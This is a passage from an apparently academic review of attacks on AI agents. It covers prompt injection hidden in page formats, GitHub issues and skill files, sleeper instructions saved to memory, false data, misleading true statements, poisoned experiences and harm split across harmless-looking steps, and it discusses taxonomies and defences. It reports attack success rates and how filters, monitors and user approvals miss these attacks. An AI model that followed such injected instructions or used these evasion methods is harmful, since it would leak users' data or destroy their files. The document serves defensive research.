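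The format of a web page can affect whether a model detects an attack, even when the instruction appears in every format. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, gave 16 models the same pages as HTML source, as Markdown and as an accessibility tree, the outline that screen readers use. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any format counted, though false alarms from the three formats also add up. Detection in Markdown fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that posed as user preferences, advertised tools or assigned the model a new role, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Chen and colleagues moved or discarded any injection that did not appear in every format, including a screenshot, so these figures don't cover instructions hidden in comments or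 headers.

### Instructions in plain view that fit the task

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack that hid nothing. GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories and report problems as "issues", and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to such services. The company used a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, and the company opened one that contained an injection.

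The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the injected issue, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the public repository), which anyone could read. The leak included information about private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

A maintainer who opened the issue would have seen the same words as the agent. Chang and colleagues describe the issue as crafted to look like one that needed investigating, but the demonstration did not test whether maintainers would have accepted it. The demonstration used Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to approve each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who did watch would see the agent read a repository and open a pull request, both routine steps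 in this kind of work.

An inspector who tracked the data would notice private information moving into a public repository. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak but would also block legitimate work across repositories. The company reports that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the attack, but it gives no detection rates and sells a competing product.

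In August 2025, GitHub announced a check that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). It probably would not have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because personal details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad don't look like access tokens.

An instruction in a skill isn't suspicious in itself, because the whole file consists of instructions. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) contains 202 test cases built from 23 skills. In one, the added line is an instruction to back up every edited presentation to a server. The agent should comply if company policy approves that server, but if policy forbids such transfers, following the line leaks documents. The benchmark therefore runs ambiguous cases like this one with a policy that permits the action, with one that forbids it, and with no policy.

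Schmotz and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 80% for frontier models. They also explain that separating instructions from data helps little here, because a skill would be useless to a model that ignored all its instructions. A reviewer could catch the backup line by knowing which servers the company had approved, but not just by knowing what skills usually look like.

An injection can also fit the task by asking for a result close to the correct one. The near-correct payments described earlier come from NTBench, a benchmark that Gong and colleagues published in October 2026. They had a language model propose altered versions of the correct answer to each task, along with an instruction requesting each alteration. One set of altered answers contains errors, such as a wrong starting time in an announcement, and the other contains harmful content, such as a private phone number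 added to an accurate announcement. Automated checks and human reviewers assessed whether the altered answers were wrong or harmful.

Each attack was a bare instruction placed in a document or tool result. For comparison, Gong and colleagues used instructions with unrelated aims, such as inserting an advertisement. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, excluding deviations that also occurred without an attack. The language tasks are question answering, summarisation and code completion. The agent tasks shown are from AgentDyn, a test environment that covers shopping, GitHub and daily life.

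| Model | Language: unrelated | Language: incorrect | Language: harmful | Agent: unrelated | Agent: incorrect | Agent: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 17.2 |
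| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 11.8 |

All seven models were more vulnerable to both kinds of near-target attack than to unrelated attacks. On the language tasks, one attempt at a near-correct error succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated result. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist injections, rose from 3.2% to 36.7%.

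One explanation is that models have learned to reject requests that abandon the user's task but not requests for small changes to the answer. The experiment can't isolate that cause. A model that had seen the task and a correct answer wrote each near-target instruction, while the unrelated instructions came from a general pool, so tailoring may account for part of the gap. Grading errors are unlikely to explain differences this large. In an audit, human experts judged 87% to 98% of sampled targets valid, depending on the category, and agreed with the automated judge on 91% to 93% of sampled language-task results.

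"Near" describes the result the attacker wants, not the appearance of the injected text. Gong and colleagues didn't have anyone inspect the text for the instructions. A careful reader might well notice a bare command in the middle of an article. But to catch a wrong total in an invoice summary, someone would have to compare it with the invoice.

### Instructions that wait

A malicious instruction can also cause harm after the request in which the agent reads it. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as the user had asked, then followed the injected text and asked whether the information was helpful. A positive or negative reply made it save a malicious instruction to its memory, and that instruction later influenced responses containing the user's secrets. A reviewer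 of the first conversation would see a summary and a polite question, although Copilot's memory would contain an instruction that the user had never asked it to save.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this pattern a sleeper attack. Let $h_t$ be the record of the agent's work on the user's request number $t$, and let $s_t$ be what the agent has stored when that request arrives. The indicator $U(h_t)$ is 1 if the attacker achieves the goal during that request and 0 otherwise. A successful sleeper attack then has the form

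$$U(h_t)=0, \qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,h_t), \qquad U(h_{t+k})=1.$$

The agent reads the hostile text during request $t$ without causing the intended harm. The update $f$ stores the text, and the agent acts on it $k$ requests later. A filter that checks only what the agent retrieves during the later request will miss the text, because it is already in storage.

Li and colleagues tested seven models with simulated tools. The agent kept the planted instruction in the session's conversation history, in a separate memory or in a reusable skill that it could update. In a baseline condition, the agent could act on the planted instruction within a single request. Fixed rules checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool calls in the right order and with the right details. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for planted instructions that waited for a later request.

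| Model | Single request | Later, from session | Later, from memory | Later, from skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.1 | 37.7 | 80.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.2 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 74.1 | 21.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1 | 13.0 | 35.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7 | 13.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
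| Mean | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |

On average, stored instructions succeeded three to four times as often as those in the single-request baseline, but results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 never acted on an instruction left in the session, and Llama-3.3-70B never acted on one stored as a skill. Delay may not be the only cause of the increase, because each type of storage had its own attack template with different wording.

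In another version, the planted instruction makes the agent ask the user for missing information before it acts. The mean success rate rose from 0.5% in the baseline to between 25.7% and 39.0% with stored instructions. In one run, a user asked about coffee shops, and the agent requested the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. It then gave that person access to the repository and returned a list of coffee shops. A user who noticed that the requested details were unrelated to the question could have stopped the attack.

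A failed attack can leave the instruction in place. When the target was memory, agents wrote to it in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4% of runs. In cases where the write succeeded but the attack failed, Li and colleagues tried one more trigger in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the cumulative success rate among runs with a successful write from 41.0% to 85.6%. Starting a new session therefore offers little protection if the memory survives, and a benchmark that stops after one trigger can underestimate the risk.

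The effect also appeared outside the simulation. In OpenCode, a real agent framework with working file, database and web tools, planted instructions succeeded in 46.0% of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 18.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model was tested on 50 cases, using synthetic data in isolated workspaces.

### Why one defence may miss the other attacks

One kind of attack exploits the difference between what people and agents see, another exploits the difference between what belongs to a task and what the user authorised, and a third exploits the delay between when text arrives and when it takes effect. The table gives the likely result of several common checks, based on reasoning rather than measurement.

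| Check | Instruction missing from view | Instruction that fits the task | Instruction that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads the displayed document | misses it | may accept it | may notice it, if it is displayed |
| Filter removes invisible characters and comments | removes it | leaves it in place | leaves it in place, if it is displayed |
| User approves every tool call | may notice an unrelated call | may approve a routine-looking call | may notice the call, but not its source |
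| System blocks transfers of private data to public places | stops leaks | stops leaks but not wrong answers | stops leaks at the later request |
| Reviewer checks what the agent saves | sees nothing unless the agent saves it | sees nothing unless the agent saves it | can catch it before it acts |
| Developer tests the agent on sample tasks | may trigger it | may trigger it | misses it if the condition never occurs |

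The last row also matters for some automatic defences. Chang and colleagues note that certain detectors run the agent on a disguised version of the user's task, or on a question with a known answer, and look for signs of interference. An instruction triggered only by a payment request will stay inactive during such a test.

The results also give reason to doubt that resistance carries over from one kind of attack to another. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted most attacks within a single request but acted on 92.6% of the instructions stored as skills. Meta-SecAlign-70B rejected most instructions with unrelated aims but was much less reliable when the requested result was close to the right one. Claude Code's detection of invisible characters wouldn't help with the GitHub issue, which contained nothing invisible.

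A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out tasks on pages containing injections and, in a separate test, to classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Detection scores are therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent on tasks.

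An attacker can also change the disguise after a failure. When Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise an injection's wording, format and position, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rates against seven agents rose from 0.5–4.0% to 31–95%. The revisions could change the kind of disguise, so a filter built for one kind may only make the attacker switch to another.

A defense can work against several of these attacks if it limits what the agent can do instead of judging what it reads. An agent with no way to send data out can't leak a file, whether the instruction came from an invisible comment, a GitHub issue or a memory saved last month. But that restriction doesn't prevent the agent from putting a wrong total in a summary, and it can't be used on an agent that has to send email.

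Li and colleagues compared defences for stored text on four models. The defence that worked best on average checked incoming tool results and blocked unsafe writes to memory and skills. It cut the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%. That average includes attacks that plant false information instead of instructions.

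## Attacks that contain no complete malicious instruction

An agent can send money to an attacker without reading any malicious instruction, as with the replaced account number in the earlier invoice fraud example. *SPA* (2026), a design for protecting agents that keep data between requests, describes this as an attack on data flow, in which the agent still follows the user's plan but the attacker has chosen one of the values in it.

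Some definitions of prompt injection leave out attacks that insert false information rather than instructions. In *SecPO*, the attacker inserts instructions into data and succeeds if the model completes the task they describe. A false account number describes no task, so a benchmark built on this definition would not test it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also describes injection as a model following embedded instructions, but it judges security by outcome. It considers an agent secure if an injection can make it leak only what a reference agent would also leak. This test could catch a leak caused by any kind of text, but it could miss a payment to the wrong account, which need not leak anything.

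Instead of giving instructions, an attacker can supply false data, supply true but misleading statements, or spread the harm over steps that each look innocuous.

### False data that the agent trusts

Tool results usually mix text from different sources. An email tool, for example, returns the sender's address, which the mail service supplies, together with the body, which the sender wrote. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call the address trusted data, $D_T$, and the body untrusted data, $D_U$. Let $I$ stand for the instructions from the developer and user, $D_A$ for the attacker's text, and $\|$ for embedding one text in another. An instruction injection succeeds when

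$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)\big),$$

and an agent data injection succeeds when

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)\big).$$

The left side is the same in both, because the attacker can write only in the untrusted part. The right side shows the input as the model treats it. The model treats the attacker's text as an order after an instruction injection, whereas after a data injection it continues the user's task but relies on that text as though the tool itself had supplied it. For example, if a user tells a coding agent to apply only fixes that a project's maintainers recommend, the agent may try to follow that instruction but still run a stranger's command because it mistook the stranger for a maintainer.

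The altered account number doesn't fit the second formula, because the agent correctly reads it as a line in a supplier's document. Choi and colleagues likewise exclude résumés that contain invented work experience, which a screening model correctly reads as the applicant's own text. Keeping trusted and untrusted data apart would therefore stop the false maintainer but not the false account number. To catch that, someone has to compare the number with the supplier's registered details.

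To measure how often models confuse the two kinds of data, the team asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote a comment or how many events a calendar contained. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web page data. The web page rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that this test had only about 15 attacks, so its comparisons between models are imprecise. The questions also don't measure how often this confusion would lead a model to take a harmful action.

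A second test, which came closer to harmful actions, used GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo with 108 new data injections and 935 of the existing instruction injections. The instruction injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under every defence, while the data injections succeeded far more often.

| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | classifies incoming text | 50.0 |
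| AlignmentCheck | compares actions with the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7 |
| Random labels | marks trusted fields with unpredictable codes | 28.7 |
| CaMeL, no policy | keeps outside data from the model that chooses tools | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal | also tracks where data came from | 23.1 |
| Progent | limits tool calls with policies | 22.2 |
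| CaMeL, strict | also tracks indirect influence of data | 0.0 |

Prompt Guard flagged 34.9% of the instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 data injections through because the agent's actions matched the user's request. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one. The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. The normal version sometimes failed to track where data had come from, which Choi and colleagues reported to its developers as a bug.

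The contrast with instruction injection is smaller than it appears from the two sets of numbers. With no added defence, GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of the instruction injections, so the defences had almost nothing to prevent. The instruction injections were AgentDojo's stock attacks, which barely work on strong recent models, whereas the data injections were new. The experiment shows that most of these defences miss false data, but not that false data works better than an instruction tailored to the same model.

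The attack also worked on real products. While summarising product reviews, the web agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser clicked an element the attacker had chosen, which on a shop's page could be the button that completes a purchase. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command, treating it as a maintainer's fix, and merged a malicious code change without examining the real code. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the web attack because it gives page elements random identifiers.

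User approval did little to help. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't specify which element it meant to click. The coding agents showed the user their reasoning, which relied on the false data and so made the command look justified. The action therefore looked benign in the approval message, but this doesn't establish whether the injected text would look ordinary to a person reading the original page.

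### True statements that mislead

Checking against a reliable record can expose a forged author or a wrong account number, but there is nothing to correct when every statement the attacker adds is true.

Language-model judges rarely managed to pick out the sentences that Hu and colleagues added. In one example from code review, a model correctly identifies a function with an HTML injection flaw as vulnerable. The attacker then adds a note saying that one write to memory stays within bounds. The note is accurate and irrelevant to the flaw, but the model now calls the function safe, with a stated confidence of 0.98.

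Formally, the attacker picks one link $w$ between the evidence $E$ and the conclusion, and adds a sentence $\delta$ that targets only that link. The sentence must follow from the evidence, $E \models \delta$, and it must question whether the link applies or suffices without asserting the opposite conclusion. A simplified model of a choice between two answers shows when this can work. Let $\gamma$ be the correct answer's lead over its rival, $d$ the part of that lead that depends on the link, and $\eta$ the largest fraction of the link's strength that a permissible sentence can remove. The attacker can reverse the answer exactly when

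$$\eta\, d > \gamma.$$

A weak qualification is enough if the two answers were close to begin with.

The experiments tested 18 models on two tasks, answering medical questions from abstracts and spotting vulnerable code. For each input, an attacking model wrote up to ten sentences, and the team tried each one separately. An attack succeeded if any sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The average success rate was 54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight models.

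The code task accounts for much of the second figure. Half the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the open-weight models classified only 54.4% correctly. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the models barely favored over the alternative, so it isn't surprising that ten attempts reversed 93.1% of them. The medical results are more informative because the same models started at 64.9% accuracy. The attack reversed 66.8% of their correct answers on that task.

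Allowing ten attempts also assumes that the attacker can see the victim's answers. On the medical task, the first sentence reversed about 19% of the proprietary models' correct answers, while the best of ten reversed 57.8%. In a separate test on ten models, the attacker had to commit to one sentence without feedback, like someone who edits an invoice and never sees the result. Success rates in that test ranged from 20.5% to 83.1%, with 26.8% for GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate model on the medical task.

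The wording of the sentence matters. On 100 cases per task with three attempts each, the misleading sentences succeeded 26.5 percentage points more often than neutral restatements of the same evidence, and 22.0 points more often than sentences that qualified a less important link. Some of the misleading sentences may have been false. GPT-5.6-luna, which both wrote and checked them, found invented facts in 11.9% of the successful medical sentences and 4.2% of the successful sentences about code.

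An attacker can also mislead an agent using only truthful statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, selected and ordered truthful posts about six news events so that they suggested a rumour without presenting it as established fact. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and the agent concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. Because a rumour may be true, this rate measures how often agents accepted a claim on poor grounds, whether or not the claim was false.

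That experiment also shows that such attacks are hard to detect from the model's behaviour. The team built synthetic cases in which they knew whether the posts supported the conclusion. Individual posts influenced the models in much the same way whether the evidence was sound or misleading, and an alarm calibrated on short fragments went off for 81% to 100% of the well-supported accounts. Another monitor, which looked for a single post that directly established the claim, improved the agents' accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But it found such a post in only 38.8% of the feeds about claims that were not rumours, so it would also cast doubt on many ordinary conclusions.

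#### Experiences that are correct but do not transfer

Some agents review their past tasks and store general lessons for later use. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, studied an attacker with an ordinary user account who submits worked examples to such an agent, hoping that it will draw the wrong lesson and apply it in other sessions. Let $t_e$ be an unusual task, $s_e$ its solution and $m_e$ the method behind the solution. Two conditions define the examples:

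$$\mathcal{O}(t_e, s_e) = \text{True}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[S(t, m_e)\big] < \epsilon.$$

The first condition requires an objective check $\mathcal{O}$ to accept the solution. The second requires the method to solve less than a small share $\epsilon$ of ordinary tasks drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, where $S(t, m_e)$ is 1 if the method solves task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a method that ignores the cents on every line gives the right total for an invoice in whole euros, so an inspector who checks the arithmetic on that invoice finds no error, but it gives the wrong total for most other invoices.

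Examples that only meet these conditions have a fairly small effect. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, they achieved the attacker's aim in 14.6% of cases in mathematics, 10.3% in medicine and 17.5% in tool use. When the attacker added a warning that something catastrophic would happen if the agent did not use the method, the rates rose to 59.1%, 52.0% and 71.9%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the warning, and the two conditions mainly describe how the attack is disguised. Because the catastrophe is invented, the warning is not a correct experience in any ordinary sense.

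The disguise did help against an auditor, a language model that screened inputs and memories for harmful content, factual errors and bad logic. On the mathematics tasks, the auditor cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but this attack's rate fell only from 59.1% to 40.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether a lesson transfers to other tasks before the agent stores it, which directly addresses the second condition. The attack had only a marginal effect when normal cases dominated the batch the agent reviewed, so an agent with many honest users may be harder to mislead than these rates imply.

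### Harm spread over innocuous steps

The attacks in *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) use requests that an agent would normally be right to fulfil. In the main example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy. Later the user asks it to clear out old archives, and the agent destroys the last copy. Each request is complete and sounds like housekeeping, unlike the multi-payload attacks in some taxonomies, which divide one instruction among several inputs.

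The team generated 483 such sequences and tested them on eight models. The mean success rate was 91.2% with up to three attempts at the final step. A GPT-4.1 judge rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's prompts as harmful, and the agents refused less than 4% of the time. In the same environments, the judge rated 0.0% of STAC's prompts as harmful, compared with 27.4% for MT-AgentRisk, a method that also breaks a harmful task into steps but doesn't require each step to look harmless.

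These stealth figures are for individual prompts, and the sequences were built to score well on that measure. GPT-4.1 also planned the attacks and wrote the prompts for the final step, so a judge from another model family might find more to object to. Li and colleagues say they did not test monitors that inspect a whole sequence, for example by reading the audit log or comparing the files before and after. In the file example, comparing the files would show that the document was gone.

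The results also suggest that spreading the harm across steps accounts for only part of the success. On 390 cases, the full sequence succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single prompt with the same final goal and no earlier steps succeeded 72.8% of the time. The tested agents also received a prepared history in which the earlier steps had already happened, rather than carrying out those steps themselves. An attacker would need considerable control over the session to supply that history. In a test with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover what the environment contained, the success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5%.

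A later study, *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested a monitor of the whole run. It had a small model keep a running record of security-relevant events and check each pending action against that record. The monitor reduced STAC's success rate from 100.0% to 8.3%, with benign utility at 94.4%. This is strong evidence that the sequences look much less innocent as a whole than step by step. It is less clear how well such a monitor would work against an attacker who plans around it, and Li and colleagues warn that replaying their published sequences against a defence can't answer that.

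#### When the agent does the splitting

The attacker may not need to plan the steps. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied systems in which one model divides a request into subtasks and passes them to other agents. In one scenario, an employee asks for live customer account figures to be available on board members' personal devices before a meeting. The system plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each subtask is routine office work, but together they send personal data outside the company without the approval its policy requires.

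The input filter flagged none of the 14 requests in the study, and 10 of them (71%) led to plans that the team counted as violations. A model had written several versions of each request, and the team selected among them partly for their ability to evade filters, so the filter's result is not a fair measure of how often filters catch such requests. A plan counted as a successful attack only if the team's own detector classified it as unsafe, so the definition of success guaranteed the team's finding that this detector, combined with a set of data-flow rules, caught all ten successful attacks.

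Ahad and colleagues also say that no improvement to a classifier that checks subtasks one by one could close the gap. Their argument uses a fragmentation score for a plan $P$ with subtasks $T_i$,

$$\mathrm{FS}(P) = 1 - \max_{i,\,c} f_c(T_i),$$

where $f_c(T_i)$ is the suspicion that classifier $c$ assigns to a subtask. A plan gets past every classifier with threshold $\tau$ exactly when $\mathrm{FS}(P) > 1 - \tau$. This follows from the definition and says nothing about classifiers nobody has tried, since a better one would assign a higher suspicion and lower the score. The study contains some evidence that better ones are possible. A language-model judge found a violation within a single subtask in all 14 plans. Among the other classifiers, WildGuard flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, though it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones.

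The total variation bound gives a sounder argument. If a step is equally common in attacks and legitimate plans, an inspector who sees only that step can do no better than guess which it belongs to. Compressing a file probably comes close to meeting this condition, while publishing customer records to an outside service is probably much more common in attacks.

### Injection, misinformation or misuse?

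Researchers could reasonably classify these attacks as injection, misinformation or misuse, partly because the three categories describe different aspects of an attack. Injection refers to how the text reaches the agent, misinformation to what the text leads a reader to believe, and misuse to who is giving the orders.

A misleading true sentence is arguably prompt injection because an outsider writes it, the agent retrieves it, and the agent then departs from what its user wanted. Restricting who can add notes to a code review would stop both this sentence and an injected command. Choi and colleagues use similar reasoning to class false data as indirect prompt injection, even though it contains no command. But the label obscures how the agent should respond. An agent should refuse to obey a stranger's command, but it should read a true statement about the evidence and give it the right weight.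 Training a model to ignore instructions in data does not teach it how to weigh such statements.

Misinformation is a natural name for attacks that mislead with true statements, because the damage comes through a mistaken belief and the same sentence might mislead a human reviewer. "Paltering", which Hu and colleagues borrow from research on human deception, is more exact because misinformation usually implies a falsehood. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), for example, uses "misinformation" for false claims backed by fabricated evidence, which raised models' belief scores for those claims by 93.0% on average. A defender can at least try to refute fabricated evidence. The stored experiences that Wang and colleagues studied fit neither term well, because the agent itself writes the false general rule. They are closer to clean-label poisoning, with worked examples in place of training data.

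Harm spread over steps is better classified as misuse, at least in the form researchers have tested. In both studies, the attacker is the user, or someone using the user's account, and the agent does what that person asks. The victims are the company and whoever needed the document. Defences that separate the user's instructions from outside data don't address this, because the harmful requests arrive as trusted instructions.

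If the steps came instead from an invoice that recommended archiving old files and a later email that suggested clearing out the archives, the agent could carry out the same sequence. Its user would then be the victim, and the attack would count as indirect prompt injection, which Li and colleagues left to future work. An employee who had never heard of the approval rule could also send the request for live customer figures in good faith, word for word, and the agent would produce the same unlawful-looking plan with no attacker involved.

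## How taxonomies of these attacks are built

Published taxonomies, which sort attacks into named categories, can mix different aspects of an attack, as the labels injection, misinformation and misuse do. The security company HiddenLayer released one in 2025 that listed data leakage, jailbreaking and evading filters among attackers' objectives. *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) acknowledges that these entries were not all the same kind of thing. Leaking data is a result, whereas evading a filter is usually a step towards some other goal, so one attack could belong under both.

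Taxonomy designers have to decide what they are classifying, what justifies including a category, whether one attack can belong to several categories, and whether labels describe the attacker's intention or the outcome. They also need to check that other people would assign the same labels.

### Decisions behind the categories

The number of attacks in AgentDojo depends on what a taxonomy counts as one attack. Chang and colleagues, who published a taxonomy with nine dimensions in November 2026, classify an injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it, so they treat each of AgentDojo's 949 pairs of instruction and task as a separate case. Damianakis and Psounis classify only the wording of the injected text, removing the attacker's specific request where possible, and find 36 templates in the same benchmark.

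A rule for adding dimensions keeps a taxonomy from growing with every new attack technique. Chang and colleagues include a dimension only if it expresses a distinction that no other dimension fully expresses, and if changing its value makes a material difference to defence. The change may affect whether an existing defence can address the attack, what the defence has to observe, where it has to intervene, what it assumes, or what resources it needs.

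Whether an attack changes the agent's stored state qualifies as a dimension of a taxonomy because it can affect whether a defence works. A defence that limits what untrusted documents can make an agent do may stop an instruction that the agent follows immediately but miss one that it first saves to memory, unless the defence also controls what the agent writes there.

A taxonomy's categories can be exclusive or independent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) put each of 284 attacks on agents into exactly one of eight classes, so the class totals add up to 284. However, this forces a choice when an attack combines two mechanisms. Chang and colleagues let nine binary dimensions vary independently, which preserves such combinations but produces $2^9 = 512$ possible categories.

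Chang and colleagues also label an attack by what the attacker designed it to do. An injection designed to leave the user's task intact keeps that label even if a weak agent fails the task, so the label doesn't change when the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Lu objects that analysts can observe prompts and system behaviour but not intentions, and therefore separates observable techniques from inferred objectives. Labelling by designed effect therefore works in experiments, where the intent is known, but an analyst who finds a strange line in a real invoice has to guess the label.

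Agreement between labellers can look better than it is when it is measured only on items they both identified. Truong-Le and colleagues had two people code the same 98 sources independently. The coders chose the same class for 78.6% of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified, with a kappa of 0.75 (a score that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). But their two lists together contained 367 attacks, and only 164 appeared in both. The coders agreed fairly well on how to classify an attack but much less on where one attack ended and another began. The team settled the differences by going back to the sources.

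### The nine dimensions

Each dimension in Chang and colleagues' taxonomy has two values. The last column of the table shows which value applies to the inconspicuous version of the invoice. In that version, a line among the payment terms says that copies of processed invoices go to an outside mailbox. The user has asked only for a summary.

| Dimension | Values | What a labeller needs to know | Invoice |
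|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | untrusted source / trusted source | the system's trust policy | untrusted, under most policies |
| Fragmentation | single-payload / multi-payload | the injected text | single-payload |
| Presentation visibility | visible / hidden | the text and the inspection view | visible |
| Instruction interpretability | directly interpretable / transformation required | the text and the reviewer's background | directly interpretable |
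| Conditionality | unconditional / conditional | the text | unconditional |
| Agent state modification | non agent modifying / agent modifying | the text and what the agent retains | non agent modifying |
| Topic relation | off-topic / on-topic | the text and the user's task | probably on-topic |
| Intended effect | tool-selection manipulation / content-only manipulation | the text, the user's task and the available tools | tool-selection manipulation |
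| Original-task completion | task disrupting / task preserving | the text and the user's task | task preserving |

The *source label* follows the system's own policy and doesn't imply that the content is safe. If a system trusts internal email, a malicious message counts as trusted when an employee sends it but not when a stranger does. *Fragmentation* describes whether the attack is split across the attacker's inputs, regardless of how many actions the agent takes. One web page that sets out a theft in several steps is a single payload, while two pages that each supply half of the instructions are a multi-payload attack.

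*Visibility* is whether a reader can see a text, and *interpretability* is whether they can understand it once they see it. An instruction in a web page's HTML comments is hidden but easy to understand once exposed. In a demonstration against Claude's computer-use feature, a PDF displayed a destructive command in encoded form, so a reader could see the text but had to decode it to understand it.

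An attack is *conditional* if it depends on something not yet settled, such as who the user is or what they ask. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a malicious spreadsheet cell takes effect when the user asks about one particular customer. *Agent state modification* covers lasting changes to the agent's memory, preferences, skills or configuration, but not changes to outside files.

The other three dimensions compare the attack with what the user wanted. Replacing an invoice summary with an advertisement is *off-topic*, while reporting a lower total in the summary is *on-topic*. An attack that adds, removes or reorders the agent's actions counts as *tool-selection manipulation*, even if it also changes some content. An attack that changes only the details of the actions or the final answer is *content-only*, as when an expected payment goes to the wrong account. If the user wants to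 send a report to a supervisor, an injection that sends it to the attacker instead disrupts *task completion*, and one that sends it to both people preserves it.

#### Labelling the invoice step by step

Two labels can be assigned from the injected text alone. The attack is a single payload because the one line contains all of it. It is unconditional because Chang and colleagues' rules don't count ordinary preconditions of a task, such as the one expressed by "processed", as conditions. It would be conditional if the line applied only when the user asked to pay the invoice.

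Four labels depend on the system or the reviewer. A company that treats suppliers' documents as outside content would label the source untrusted. If its policy trusted registered suppliers and the attacker had broken into a supplier's account, the same line would come from a trusted source. The line is visible on the printed page, and a bookkeeper can understand it without decoding. It is not agent modifying, because it doesn't ask the agent to save anything. If an agent had no memory or other lasting state, a labeller could rule out "agent modifying" without reading the line.

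The remaining classifications depend on the user's request. Sending an email is an action the user didn't request, so the intended effect is tool-selection manipulation. The user still gets a correct summary, so the attack preserves the task.

Topic relation is less clear. The attack concerns the same invoice that the user asked about, but under the labelling rules, sharing a data source isn't enough to make an attack on-topic. One example that the team generated supports the "on-topic" label. In it, an injection that emails files to an outsider changes from off-topic to on-topic when it also sends the attendees' addresses that the user had requested. By analogy, sending out the document that the user wants summarised is on-topic.

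The blatant version of the invoice, which orders any AI assistant to stop its work and send the file, gets the same labels on eight of the nine dimensions. The remaining label differs because this version disrupts the task by telling the agent to abandon the summary. The two versions look very different to a bookkeeper, but the labels don't record that difference.

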